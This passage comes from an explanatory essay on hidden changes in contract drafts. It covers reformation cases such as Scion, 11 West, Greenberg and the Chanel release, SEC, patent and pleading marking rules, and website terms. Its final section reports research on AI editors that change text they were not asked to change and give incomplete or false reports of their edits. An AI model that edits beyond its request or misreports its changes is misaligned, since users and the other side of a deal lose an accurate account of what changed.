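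Bronstein left good evidence of what he had noticed in the draft. Four days after receiving the clause, he asked for a small wording change in the misplaced paragraph, so he must have read it closely. On a later deal, he accepted without comment a formula for Scion's pay that put the return of capital first.

Scion argued on appeal that ASB had to show some trickery, not just silence. The court agreed that there had been no trickery but still ruled for ASB. A party can get reformation by showing that it was mistaken and that the other side knew and stayed silent. The court overruled its earlier decisions to the extent that they had required more.

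The court also held that ASB's failure to read the agreements did not bar reformation. ASB's president had read the first agreement and relied on his staff and lawyers to tell him what changed in the later ones, which the court thought reasonable for a senior executive. Failure to read a contract is still not a ground for cancelling it in Delaware. The distinction makes sense because reformation gives both sides the deal they made, while cancellation takes it away from a party who may have done nothing wrong.

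The parties later amended one of the agreements and "ratified and confirmed" its other terms. Steele held that this did not count against ASB, because ASB had not actually known of the error. So if the mill signs a routine amendment before it discovers the bakery's unmarked change, it does not lose its claim by confirming the rest of the contract.

The trial judge had also awarded ASB more than $3.2 million in legal fees, but the appeal court overturned that award. The contract let ASB recover fees it had incurred, but its law firm had handled the case free of charge to avoid a malpractice claim.

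Delaware's rule can exclude some unmarked changes because a party seeking reformation must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, a specific earlier understanding that differs from the signed text. ASB had an email setting out the bonus terms and Scion's reply agreeing to all of them. Wisconsin does not require an earlier understanding, so Hennig could ask for reformation without proving that he and Ahearn had a deal before the last draft. In the California opinion about the promise worth $1, the parties had never agreed on how to divide the price, so a Delaware court might well refuse to restore the $2 million. The buyer would probably have to sue for fraud instead.

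### When the mistaken party loses

Anu Allen, the dismissed Chanel employee who changed "including" to "excluding", did better than Hand, at least at first. She sued Chanel in September 2012, claiming discrimination, harassment and wrongful termination under three federal statutes and New York's human rights law. Chanel asked Judge Patterson, of the federal court in Manhattan, to dismiss the case because she had signed the release.

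Chanel argued, reasonably, that Allen had given up "all claims" under either version, JD Supra reports. The altered sentence released all claims "excluding, but not limited to" discrimination, which Adams points out makes no sense. The judge denied Chanel's motion without deciding which version was the contract. He reasoned that by changing the word, Allen had "manifested an intent to preserve her right to file a discrimination claim", so she had not knowingly and voluntarily given up that right, whatever the parties had agreed. The case went on to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence.

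The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hand*, since both employees secretly rewrote a release to save their discrimination claims. But the judges in *Hand* asked whose version of the document should stand, while the judge in Chanel's case asked whether the employee had knowingly given up her right to sue. The second question comes from employment law and would not arise in a dispute over the price of flour. It has become more important since *Hand* because Congress amended the age-discrimination statute in 1990 to require that any waiver of an age claim be knowing and voluntary.

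The ruling is therefore little help to someone who plants a change in an ordinary commercial contract. It also came early in the case, and Adams hoped that a court considering the whole case would take the apparent subterfuge into account. One of his commenters noted, however, that the judge had treated Chanel's motion as one for summary judgment, which would give the ruling slightly more weight. The ruling did not settle whether Allen could keep the $14,940. The remedy that the concurring judge preferred in *Hand* would suit her case rather well, because Chanel would get its money back and she could still sue.

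Vice Chancellor Glasscock (2019), in *In re 11 West Partners, LLC*, refused to reform three Delaware agreements that two of the signers had not read. Erwin Gonzalez, Adam Goldenberg and Abraham Eisenstat invested in property in Oakland, California. After much argument and with time running out, they agreed that Goldenberg would have the final say on their first project. For the next, they hired a new law firm, which Goldenberg asked to keep the documents as similar as possible to the first set. An associate who apparently didn't know about the first agreement started from an unrelated template that required all three partners to agree on major decisions.

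The firm sent the draft with a cover letter advising the partners to read it. Gonzalez did, and noticed the new term. Goldenberg and Eisenstat signed without reading it, and did the same with two later agreements that copied it. They discovered the clause in early 2017, after Goldenberg had fallen out with Gonzalez, partly over Gonzalez's vote in the presidential election. By then they wanted to remove Gonzalez, but he had a veto.

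Their failure to read did not defeat the claim, and the judge assumed that they really had been mistaken. They lost because Gonzalez had not known about the mistake. He thought the new clause was the agreed answer to a question the partners had left open. It gave Eisenstat more power too, so Gonzalez had no particular reason to expect him to object. The judge also found that the partners had never agreed who would control the later projects. According to papers given to investors, Goldenberg's decision would be final in a deadlock, but the next sentence was a warning that a deadlock might happen anyway.

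Each partner had signed a statement that he had read the agreement. Goldenberg and Eisenstat could still bring their claim, but the statement made it harder for them to show that Gonzalez knew they were mistaken, because he could believe what they had signed. Many contracts contain a similar sentence, and a party who signs one without reading the contract may weaken her own case in the same way.

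A sender who marks his changes is in a much stronger position if a dispute arises. In January 2026, Vice Chancellor David (2026) rejected a claim by Ari Greenberg in *Greenberg v. RateGain Adara, Inc*. Greenberg had helped sell his family's marketing company and stayed on as an employee, with stock options due to vest after a year. Near the end of the negotiations, the buyer's parent company, RateGain, struck out a clause that would have kept him on the payroll until then and added one that allowed it to dismiss him earlier if the business missed its targets. It dismissed him, and he left ten days before his options could vest.

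Greenberg argued that RateGain must have known he had misunderstood the new clause. The judge disagreed because RateGain had shown the change clearly in a redline and called it a final offer, and his team of six advisers had replied that they accepted it. She also found that the two sides had never reached the earlier understanding he relied on. If RateGain had sent a clean copy with the new clause unmarked, Greenberg would still have had to prove that understanding, but his argument about what RateGain knew would have been far more plausible.

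A person can also accept changed terms without signing the changed document. In *Lafferty v. Corient Partners, LLC*, another Delaware case from 2026, a former employee said he had never agreed to an amended agreement that contained an arbitration clause. Vice Chancellor Will found that he had accepted it by signing an equity award that incorporated its terms, and that he had then taken the economic benefits. An employee who receives such an award should therefore ask for the current version of every document it mentions and compare it with the one she already has.

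### A change nobody noticed

These cases are hard to apply to an accidental omission. Suppose the bakery's lawyer never notices that her redline left out the change from "pays for" to "places", and both sides sign. Six months later the bakery orders $50,000 worth of flour and asks for delivery before paying.

The mill can't easily argue that both sides made the same mistake, because the bakery's lawyer chose "places" and meant it. She also didn't stay silent about a mistake she knew of, since she thought her redline was complete. In Delaware these facts would probably defeat reformation. The mill has a slightly stronger argument in Wisconsin, because Deininger cites an earlier decision that an innocent misrepresentation can justify reformation. But Hennig had to prove Ahearn's knowledge, among other things, so it is unclear how much the earlier decision would help the mill.

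The mill might also be able to cancel the contract. Section 164 of the Restatement lets a party cancel if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced it to sign, so an honest but material error can be enough. An incomplete redline is arguably such a misrepresentation. But the mill would lose the whole contract, which it may still want, and in Delaware its failure to read might prevent cancellation.

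So the mill may well have to deliver on credit because of a word nobody meant to hide. The lawyer's honesty protects her from discipline, but it also makes the change harder for the mill to undo.

Knowledge can also be divided within one side. Ahearn's lawyer did not know about the nine words, but Ahearn did, and he was the one negotiating. The haulier's finance director is a harder case. He knew he had lowered the liability cap, but he may have assumed that the lawyer's redline showed it. If so, neither he nor the lawyer knew that the mill was mistaken. The test is harder still to apply if software made the change and no person read it.

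English courts ask similar questions when deciding whether to rectify a contract. In *Thomas Bates v Wyndham's (Lingerie)*, reported in 1981, a landlord had left out of a new lease a clause sending rent disputes to an arbitrator. The tenant noticed and kept quiet, and the Court of Appeal put the clause back. In *George Wimpey v VI Construction* (2005), the same court refused to rectify a land contract whose buyer had missed a change to the payment formula, because the buyer had not proved that the seller knew of the mistake.

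### Discipline after signature

A disciplinary body can punish a lawyer, but it can't rewrite the contract for the party he misled. Daniel Gallagher's client had to go to arbitration over the horse while the Oregon bar pursued Gallagher separately. A client whose lawyer missed a hidden change may therefore need to bring a civil claim even if the opposing lawyer loses his licence.

Lawyers' conduct rules also do not cover many of the people who alter contracts. They did not apply to Ahearn, a company president who made the edit himself. His lawyer could not be disciplined for the change because he did not know about it. Hand was a lawyer, but he was acting for himself, so Rule 4.1 does not cover his conduct. Rule 8.4(c) could still apply to a lawyer who did the same today.

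The sanction a lawyer should expect for one hidden edit is hard to predict. Maryland disbarred Shauntese Trye over her altered divorce papers and Oregon suspended Gallagher, but both had also told other lies, and neither had hidden a change in an ordinary commercial draft.

A civil judgment may make discipline more likely. A disciplinary panel would have found nearly everything it needed in Hand's affidavit, but much less in a case like Hennig's, because the appeal court had decided only that a jury should hear the evidence.

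| Case | Facts | Knowledge | Duty to speak | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hand* (Michigan law, 1985) | Employee copied the company's release and added exceptions | He planned the deception | Yes | Reformation; his claims failed |
| *Hennig* (Wisconsin, 1999) | President added nine words after a series of highlighted drafts | He knew of the edit; a jury had to decide whether he knew Hennig had missed it | Possible, depending on disputed facts | New trial |
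| Chanel (New York, federal court) | Employee retyped one page and changed one word | She knew of the edit; the parties disputed whether she flagged it | Not decided | Chanel's motion failed; her claims continued |
| *Scion* (Delaware, 2013) | ASB's own lawyers put payments in the wrong order | Scion noticed and kept quiet | Knowing silence was enough for relief | Reformation |
| *11 West* (Delaware, 2019) | The partnership's new lawyers changed who controlled decisions | Gonzalez read the clause but did not know the others were mistaken | None found | Reformation refused |
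| *Greenberg* (Delaware, 2026) | Buyer changed a dismissal clause and showed it in a redline | Buyer had no reason to think Greenberg was mistaken | None found beyond the redline | Reformation refused |

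## Showing changes in official filings and published policies

Douglas Hennig had to persuade a court that he reasonably expected Lance Ahearn to mark his changes. A patent examiner never has to argue this, because a federal regulation requires applicants to mark their amendments and specifies how. Similar written rules apply to companies that offer securities to the public and, in some courts, to people who amend their pleadings. The law on published policies deals mostly with whether a company told its customers about a change, and much less with whether it showed them the altered words.

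### Amended registration statements

Before a company offers securities to the American public, it normally files a registration statement, including a prospectus for investors, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the SEC's staff raise questions, the company files an amendment, and the staff need to know what has changed.

Rule 472 (17 CFR 230.472), which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, calls for three unmarked copies of each amendment and eight more. At least five of those eight must show "clearly and precisely, by underlining or in some other appropriate manner" what the amendment changed in the registration statement. The SEC therefore gets both a clean copy and a redline, just as a careful negotiator would send both to the other side. The required numbers of copies date from paper filing, and a single electronic copy now satisfies them under the rule in eCFR's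 *Paper size; binding; sequential numbering; number of copies*.

Electronic filing also allows a much cruder mark. Under the SEC's Rule 310, *Marking changed material* (17 CFR 232.310), a company need only put a tag before and after each paragraph "containing changed material". In an HTML document, it may also mark the changes within the paragraph.

Suppose the mill wants to sell shares and discloses, in a 300-word paragraph on its risks, that four customers buy most of its flour. It then files an amendment that changes "four" to "two". The SEC's reader can see from the tags that the paragraph changed, but she still has to find the word. If the mill deletes the whole paragraph, no paragraph is left to tag, and Rule 310 has no instructions for showing the deletion. A comparison of the two filings would show both edits.

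Rule 310 also exempts financial statements and their notes from marking, so the mill could correct its revenue in those statements from $41 million to $14 million without marking the change. Under Rule 472, however, an amendment to a certified financial statement must include the accountant's consent to the use of his certificate with the amended version. This gives someone outside the company a reason to check the figures, but readers still can't tell from it which ones changed.

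Amendments on Form S-8, which companies use to register shares for their employees, need no marks. These filings normally take effect without prior staff review, which probably explains the exception. Neither marking rule sets a penalty for a missing mark.

### Patent claims

A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what its owner can stop others from making, using or selling. One word in a claim can decide whether a competitor infringes, so applicants and examiners argue over the wording much as negotiators argue over a clause.

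The marking rule is 37 CFR 1.121. BlueIron IP's *37 CFR § 1.121 Manner of making amendments in* reproduces a version that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) last modified in October 2024. An applicant who amends a claim must list every claim ever presented in the application, with a status label after each number. In the amended claim, the applicant must underline words added to the "immediate prior version" and strike through words deleted from it. The example below comes from USPTO's *Sample Format for Revised Amendment Practice* (2003), except for the last row, which shows how the claim would appear in a later amendment that left it unchanged.

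| Stage | Claim 9 |
|---|---|
| Before the amendment | A bucket with a green handle. |
| In the amendment | Claim 9 (currently amended): A bucket with a [struck through: green] [underlined: blue] handle. |
| In a later amendment | Claim 9 (previously presented): A bucket with a blue handle. |

Under the regulation, presenting a claim without marks, with a label such as "original" or "previously presented", also "will constitute an assertion that it has not been changed", so a patent applicant can't later deny having made that assertion. A negotiator who sends a redline makes the same assertion about the unmarked clauses, but only by implication, and the other side may have to prove from custom or earlier drafts that it was made.

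A claim's meaning can change even when its wording doesn't. In the USPTO's sample, claim 10 covers "the bucket of claim 9 wherein the handle is made of wood". It is correctly labeled "original" and has no marks, because the applicant hasn't changed its wording. But the amendment to claim 9 means that claim 10, which used to cover a green wooden handle, now covers a blue one. An examiner who read only the marked claims would miss this, just as the bakery's lawyer might miss a liability clause whose cross-reference now points to the wrong place.

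The rules do prevent one cause of faulty cross-references, because claims keep their numbers. If an applicant cancels claim 7, claim 8 remains claim 8, and the applicant can reinstate the cancelled claim only as a new claim with a new number. The list must still include number 7, marked as cancelled, so readers can see that a claim was deleted.

The USPTO also tries to make the marks easy to see. A line through the digit 4 is easy to miss, so the office's manual, in *Amendments, Applicant's Action*, requires applicants to put a deleted 4 in double square brackets instead. They can also strike out a few words on either side of the digit and retype them with the correction. Under the USPTO's *Revised Amendment Practice under 37 CFR 1.121 and Other Topics* (2003), applicants should not mark a single changed subscript in a chemical formula. They should strike out the whole formula and underline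 the new one, or cancel the claim and write another. The larger mark is probably worth using because the formula is short enough for readers to find the change quickly.

Marks can also make a text unreadable, so the manual allows an applicant who rewrites most of the abstract (the short summary of the invention) to submit a clean new one and cancel the old. The examiner then knows to read it from the beginning. An applicant who replaces the whole specification (the description of the invention) must submit both a clean and a marked copy, with a statement that the replacement adds no new matter.

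### What happens when an amendment breaks the patent rules

The USPTO sends the applicant a notice that identifies the faulty section and explains what is wrong. An applicant answering a non-final rejection has two months under the manual to send a corrected section. They can get more time, but if they never reply, the USPTO treats the application as abandoned. For some amendments that an applicant volunteers before examination begins, the only penalty is that the examiner proceeds without them. After a final rejection, the applicant gets no new time for corrections with the notice.

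These checks are better at catching a missing label than a hidden edit. Suppose an applicant changes "green" to "blue" in claim 9 but labels the claim "previously presented" and leaves the word unmarked. The filing appears correct. The new list replaces all the earlier ones, and the USPTO explains that it prints the patent from the latest list, so the patent could cover a blue handle that nobody had considered. In the same guidance, the USPTO tells examiners to review every claim they allow, including those the applicant has not amended, but that doesn't necessarily mean comparing each claim with its earlier version. An examiner therefore has as much reason as the mill's lawyer to run her own comparison.

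Strict formats also burden honest people. By June 2005, the current version of the rule had been in force for more than 18 months, and the USPTO was still receiving an "unexpectedly high number" of non-compliant amendments. The USPTO's *Acceptance of Certain Non-Compliant Amendments Under 37 CFR 1.121(c)* (2005) said that correcting them made extra work for applicants and staff and delayed applications. The office began to accept clear variants of the labels, such as "presently amended", but still required applicants to mark changed words. This seems the right place to be lenient, because a variant label misleads nobody, while an unmarked change in wording might.

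Examiners can edit an application too. An examiner's amendment must identify the precise point of each insertion or deletion, even if it only fixes a typographical error. She can make that correction without the applicant's permission, but she needs permission to cancel a claim or change its scope. The importance of a change therefore determines whether she needs permission, but she must identify the change either way. This is a better use of materiality than letting a sender leave "minor" edits off his redline.

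The baseline changes when a patent's owner asks the office to reissue it with corrections. According to the USPTO, he must mark his changes "relative to the patent being reissued", with brackets around omitted matter and underlining beneath additions. Suppose a bucket's handle is green in the patent, blue in his first amendment and red in his second. In the second amendment he must mark the change from green to red, whereas in an ordinary application he would mark the change from blue to red. The public has been relying on the original patent, and a competitor who makes buckets with green handles wants to know how the new claim differs from the original.

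### Amended pleadings

Several federal trial courts have local rules that require a marked copy when someone amends a complaint or an answer. In the federal court for Delaware, Local Rule 15.1 requires a party seeking permission to amend to attach the proposed pleading and a second copy showing how it differs from the old one. The party must bracket or strike through deletions and underline additions.

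The judge needs the marked copy to decide whether to allow the amendment, and the opponent needs it to prepare a response. Suppose the bakery sues the mill over late deliveries and later adds an allegation of fraud at paragraph 212 of an 80-page complaint. Without marks, the mill's lawyer has to reread all 80 pages or run a comparison, which can be harder because court files often arrive as PDFs. The judge can refuse the amendment or tell the bakery to supply a marked copy. Other courts have different rules or none, so litigants have to check their own court's rules.

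### Terms that change on a website

When a company revises its terms of service, no examiner is expecting the new version. The company's customers have usually agreed to an older version, may never have saved a copy, and don't know that a new one is coming.

The leading American case is *Douglas v. U.S. District Court*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for nine western states, decided in 2007. Joe Douglas had signed up for a long-distance telephone service that Talk America later took over. Talk America added charges, a ban on class actions and a clause sending disputes to private arbitration. It posted the revised contract on its website, and Douglas, who said nobody had told him about the changes, kept using the service for four years. The court held that he had no duty to keep checking the website for new terms and could not accept terms he didn't know had been proposed.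 It also pointed out that, without notice, he would have had to check every day and compare every word of the posted contract with his existing one.

This rule is much more lenient than the duty to read, but the two are compatible. A person who signs a contract knows she has a text to read, whereas Douglas had no reason to think there was one.

The Ninth Circuit applied the principle against a customer in *Stover v Experian Holdings* (2020). The plaintiff had agreed to Experian's 2014 terms, which allowed for later changes. She visited its website in 2018, when newer terms were in effect, but did not allege that she had received notice of them. The court held that a change-of-terms clause does not bind the parties to new terms unless both have notice of the change and an opportunity to review it. The 2014 terms therefore still applied and required her to arbitrate her claims. The decision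 suggests that posting new terms on a website, or visiting it, isn't enough to change the contract, whichever side the new terms favour.

Regulators can act even if no customer sues. In February 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, warned AI companies and others about quietly changing their terms of service or privacy policies. A company might promise to protect customers' data, then rewrite the promise so that it can share the data or train AI on it. The staff said that quietly making such a change and applying it to data already collected could be unfair or deceptive.

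The warning was staff guidance, not a new regulation, but the FTC had already brought cases on this basis. In 2023 it accused 1Health, a genetic-testing company, of widening the range of businesses that could receive customers' data, without notifying people who had already supplied theirs or getting their consent. The company settled. Even a clear notice may therefore not be enough for data that a customer supplied under an earlier promise.

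| Document | Baseline | What the sender must provide | Reader | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC registration statement | The statement before the amendment | Tags around changed paragraphs; marks within them are optional | SEC staff | The marking rules set no penalty |
| Claims in a patent application | The immediate prior version | Underlining, strike-through and status labels | Patent examiner | A notice to correct, and possible loss of the application |
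| Pleading in Delaware's federal court | The pleading to be amended | A marked copy as well as the new text | Judge and opponent | The judge can refuse the amendment |
| Consumer terms in the Ninth Circuit | The terms the customer last accepted | Notice and a chance to review, in no fixed form | Customer | The earlier terms still apply |

The sanction in the last row takes away the benefit of the change, much as BIMCO's notice does for hidden edits to its shipping form. A company that wants its new terms to bind people therefore has a good reason to announce them. The sender of a negotiated contract has less to fear from hiding a change, because the other side will normally be bound by the new text once they sign it.

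### When a reader needs both notice and marks

A document can carry notice that it has changed without marks showing which words are different. An amended annual report filed with the SEC, for example, has the letter "A" after the form's name, as in 10-K/A, under a rule published in the eCFR. An investor who sees the letter knows not to rely on the original alone, but can't tell from it whether the company has corrected a date or restated its profits.

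Suppose the bakery sells cakes online, and its privacy policy says, "We do not share your address with other companies." The bakery adds "except companies that advertise with us" and emails its 2,000 customers a notice that the policy has been updated, with a link to the full text. In the Ninth Circuit, that might well satisfy the requirement to give customers notice and a chance to review. But few customers will find the six added words, and those who try will need the old policy, which the bakery has just replaced. If the bakery instead posts an accurate redline on its website but emails nobody, most customers will never learn that the policy changed.

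These customers need both, because they relied on the old promise, do not expect it to change, and may want to act before the new one takes effect. The email should quote the old and new sentences, give the date of the change, and link to a marked copy of the whole policy. A customer who cares about her address can then close her account without having to read the whole policy.

A patent examiner waiting for an amendment already knows that something will change, so she needs only the marks. A new customer who never saw the old policy needs only the current one. If the bakery has completely rewritten the policy, its existing customers will learn more from a notice describing the important differences than from a redline.

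Even if hardly anyone reads terms of service, a journalist or consumer group can read the marked copy on customers' behalf, and the bakery can produce it with one comparison. The short notice is for customers who won't read the marked copy. The bakery should also keep each old version online with its dates, so that a customer who missed the email can find out which promise applied when she gave her address.

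## How often AI editors change text they were not asked to change

When a bakery rewrites one sentence of its privacy policy by hand, it knows which words it changed and can quote them to its customers. An AI editor asked to make the same edit may also change other sentences without the bakery knowing. Researchers published several measurements of this problem in 2026, but only one of those discussed here comes from a system built to revise contracts.

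### Three separate failures

An AI editor can make edits nobody requested, and its report of what it changed can also be wrong. An *unreported change* is any edit, requested or not, that the report omits. A *false report* contains an untrue statement about the edits.

Each can occur without the others. Suppose the bakery asks an AI editor to change the delivery period in clauses 4 and 9 of the flour contract from 30 days to 20.

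| Failure | Edits to the draft | Change report |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested change | 30 becomes 20 in both clauses, and "pays for" becomes "places" in clause 4 | Lists all three edits |
| Unreported change | 30 becomes 20 in both clauses | Lists only the edit to clause 4 |
| False report | 30 becomes 20 in clause 4 only | Lists edits to both clauses |

The bakery can easily repair the first failure, because the report mentions "places" and the bakery can restore the old words. In the second case, it has the draft it wanted, but if it writes its covering note from the report, the mill will get an incomplete list of changes. In the third, the bakery doesn't realize that the contract contains two different delivery periods.

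A single edit can also combine all three failures, for example if the AI editor leaves the change to "places" out of its report and adds "no other changes made". Most of the available figures come from comparing texts before and after an edit, so they measure the first failure and not what the user learned about it.

### Copying a contract one token at a time

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, and predicts each token from the text before it. If an AI editor returns a complete revised contract, the model has rewritten every clause, including those nobody wanted to change. It usually copies the old text well, but nothing guarantees an exact copy, and the model may replace an unusual phrase with a more common one.

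A model that copies text very accurately can still be risky to use on a long contract, because even a very low error rate adds up. Suppose a model copies each token correctly 99.99 percent of the time, and a contract has 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect copy is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 percent, so nearly two copies in three would contain at least one wrong token. With an error rate ten times lower, about one copy in ten would. These rates are invented for illustration.

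Alternatively, the model can write only an instruction, such as "in clause 4, replace 30 with 20", which ordinary software carries out. The model can still choose the wrong words to replace, but it can't miscopy the other clauses because it never writes them out.

*Reviser* (Diab, September 2026) compared the two methods in small models trained on the same editing examples. One rewrote each draft from beginning to end. The other moved a cursor through the draft, inserting and deleting tokens, while a separate program applied its actions to the text. The cursor model scored higher on a standard measure of edit quality and needed about a third as many steps. But the rewriting model was better at correcting grammar and, more surprisingly, at leaving correct text alone.

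The cursor model could have left a correct text alone by stopping at once. It did worse because editing in place prevents copying errors but not unnecessary edits. Diab's models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the size of the difference may not carry over. The distinction between copying errors and unnecessary edits should still apply, since an AI editor limited to specific replacements can still replace text it should have left alone.

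### Twenty edits in a row

Edited documents are hard to grade automatically because there is often no single correct result to compare them with. Laban, Schnabel and Neville avoided this problem in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026) by following each edit with its inverse. For example, a model might split a list into separate files by category and then merge the files again. If it does both correctly, the original list comes back. Software written for each kind of document compares the final content with the original and gives a score out of 100.

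The researchers' test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including coding, crystallography and music notation. They ran 19 models through ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits. By the end, the three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after two edits and 71.5 after 20. GPT 4.1, an older model, finished at 49.5.

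Longer documents suffered more. These are GPT 5.4's scores in a separate experiment on document size:

| Length of document | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 83.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

A sixty-page contract would usually be longer than any of these. Final scores rose by 2 to 8 points when the researchers removed the unrelated files they had supplied alongside the document to edit. A lawyer who gives an AI editor a whole deal folder instead of the one contract it needs may therefore get a worse draft.

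The kind of damage also depended on the model. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. In a contract, these errors are probably harder to catch than deletions, because a missing clause can leave a gap in the numbering, while a liability cap changed from 12 months' fees to 3 still looks normal.

Laban and his colleagues also gave four models tools for running code and writing files. All four did worse with the tools, and GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. This is weak evidence against editing by specific replacements, because GPT 5.4 still wrote out the full text of files about half the time.

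The paper attracted enough attention that its authors published a clarification, Microsoft's undated *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 percent over 20 iterations, and at less than 1 percent on average for Python code. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human supervision and a simplified set of tools. The authors do not claim that the results represent production systems, which can add checks and task-specific software.

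Those are fair limits on the result, but the clarification gives no figures for production systems, so it is unclear how much their extra checks help. A baker who pastes her contract into a general chatbot may have none of those checks.

### What the loss means for one edit

Most people who use an AI editor on a contract want a few edits, not twenty. If each edit destroys the same fraction *r* of whatever content is still correct, the figure for one edit follows from the figure for twenty:

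(1 − *r*)²⁰ = 0.75, so *r* = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.014

That is about 1.4 percent a step. The range in the clarification, 19 to 34 percent, works out at about 1.0 to 2.1 percent.

A constant rate doesn't fit the scores well. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first two edits, or about 2.9 percent per edit, and only 0.6 points in its last two. Someone who asks for one or two edits may therefore lose more than 1.4 percent per edit.

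The losses were also uneven. About 80 percent of the damage came from round trips that lost at least 10 points each, while other round trips returned nearly everything intact. Claude 4.6 Opus had at least one of these large failures in 13.7 percent of runs by the second edit and in 49.7 percent by the twentieth. A user can expect most drafts to come back in good condition and a few to come back badly damaged, so five clean drafts in a row are not much evidence that the sixth will be clean.

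Not all of this loss is unrequested change, either. If a model splits a list correctly and then merges it badly, it has failed at the requested task, but its score falls just as it would if it had altered an entry it was supposed to copy. The tasks were also harder than most contract edits. Splitting, merging and classifying caused more errors than local operations such as changing a string of text, and replacing 30 with 20 is about as local as an edit can be. The 1.4 percent figure is probably too high for that edit, although the length of a contract is a reason to expect more loss.

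The figures also depend on when the models were released. A November 2024 version of GPT 4o finished at 14.7, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, finished at 71.5. Later models may well do better still, so a user should treat 25 percent as a result from early 2026 and test the model she has.

### Repairs larger than the fault

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, September 2026) measures what models change when a much smaller edit would have been enough, whereas DELEGATE-52 measures what they lose. The researchers put one or two small faults into each of 400 short, working Python functions, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", so they knew the smallest repair for each. Half the functions needed a change to only one token, and none needed changes to more than two lines.

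They measured the size of an edit by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer text, so that identical texts score 0. If *C* is the faulty function, *G* the known repair and *M* the model's repair, then

excess = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

If a function has 100 tokens and the right repair replaces one, a model that replaces 21 has an excess of 0.21 − 0.01, or 0.20. Zhu and his colleagues counted only repairs that passed the function's tests, so a model could not score well by leaving the fault alone.

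Across 50 combinations of models and settings, the average excess was 0.195, meaning that the models changed roughly a fifth of the function on top of the repair. In one case that needed only a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and other features that weren't needed to pass the tests. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. The additions might have been sensible in a new program, but a reviewer who expected one changed line had dozens to read.

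A repair with a high excess may contain no unnecessary edits, because there can be more than one good way to repair a fault. In an audit of 100 such repairs, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. Three experienced developers also compared pairs of repairs, and in nearly every pair most of them found the one with the lower excess easier to review.

The researchers then repeated the test and also asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible. The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 combinations. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so preserving more code did not leave more faults. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort nearly halved its excess, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7's excess barely changed because its edits were already small.

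That is a large benefit from one short instruction, but two-thirds of the excess remained. Larger models and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it, but training did. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct repairs, its excess on unfamiliar kinds of fault was 0.189. When they also rewarded small edits, the excess fell to 0.050, and the model repaired slightly more of the functions. This suggests that developers can train away most of the extra editing.

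### From code to contracts

The habit of over-editing probably carries over from code to contracts, but the measured rates are less likely to. When a model found a fault in a function, it often treated the working code around it as if it might be faulty too. Zhu and his colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 most heavily over-edited repairs from five models. About 64 percent added general checks or fallbacks, and about 35 percent changed the function's outputs or its other effects. In a contract, an AI editor asked to correct a delivery period might add "subject to availability" or change "shall deliver" to "shall use reasonable efforts to deliver".

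The rate may be lower if the user gives a precise instruction. The code experiment used an open-ended request, "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function", which is closer to "please fix clause 4" than to "change 30 to 20 in clause 4". The functions also averaged only about ten lines, and an excess of a fifth at that length doesn't imply that a model would rewrite a fifth of a sixty-page contract.

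In another respect, the code results are too reassuring. A model can rename a variable throughout a program without changing what the program does, and a test can help confirm that it still works, but the bakery has no such test for its contract. Changing "pays for" to "places" replaces one word and deletes another. In a contract of 7,500 words, that is a distance of less than 0.0003, small enough to be lost in rounding, yet the mill may have to ship its flour on credit as a result. A low excess is a reasonable sign that a programmer can review an edit quickly, but it is very weak evidence that a contract still gives the parties the same rights.

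The Python result in DELEGATE-52 is a poor guide to contracts for a similar reason. Models did better on code than on natural-language documents such as recipes and fiction, and better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on those with a varied vocabulary. Contracts repeat defined terms and number their clauses, but they are written in ordinary sentences. A user could reasonably expect more damage than the 1 percent for Python, but the 25 percent average covers very different fields and is no better an estimate for contracts.

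A loss of under 1 percent in Python is compatible with widespread over-editing in the same language, because one test measures whether the content survives and the other measures whether the model changed more than it had to. A party to a contract needs good results on both, because the other side expects to see every change in the redline, including the harmless ones.

### A system that revises contracts

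*RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) reports a figure for contracts specifically. Its system uses three AI agents. The first looks for risky clauses and, for each one, writes an instruction that states the type of risk and its location, quotes the risky words, explains the problem and suggests a fix. The second revises the contract, and the third checks the result. In the main tests, all three ran on a small model with 7 billion parameters.

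The researchers recorded how often the second agent changed a clause that was not risky, and called this its "hallucination rate". They then removed parts of the first agent's instruction to see which mattered.

| Instruction to the revising agent | Rate of changes to clauses that were not risky |
|---|---|
| Complete | 4.23% |
| Without the suggested repair | 5.19% |
| Without the location | 12.47% |
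| Without the quotation | 18.68% |

When the agent was not given the exact words at fault, it often changed unrelated clauses that shared keywords with the risky one. Quoting those words prevented this in most cases. This fits what Zhu and his colleagues found when they told models to preserve the original. In both experiments, a more explicit request led to fewer extra edits. A user can apply this without special software by quoting the sentence she wants changed instead of describing the problem.

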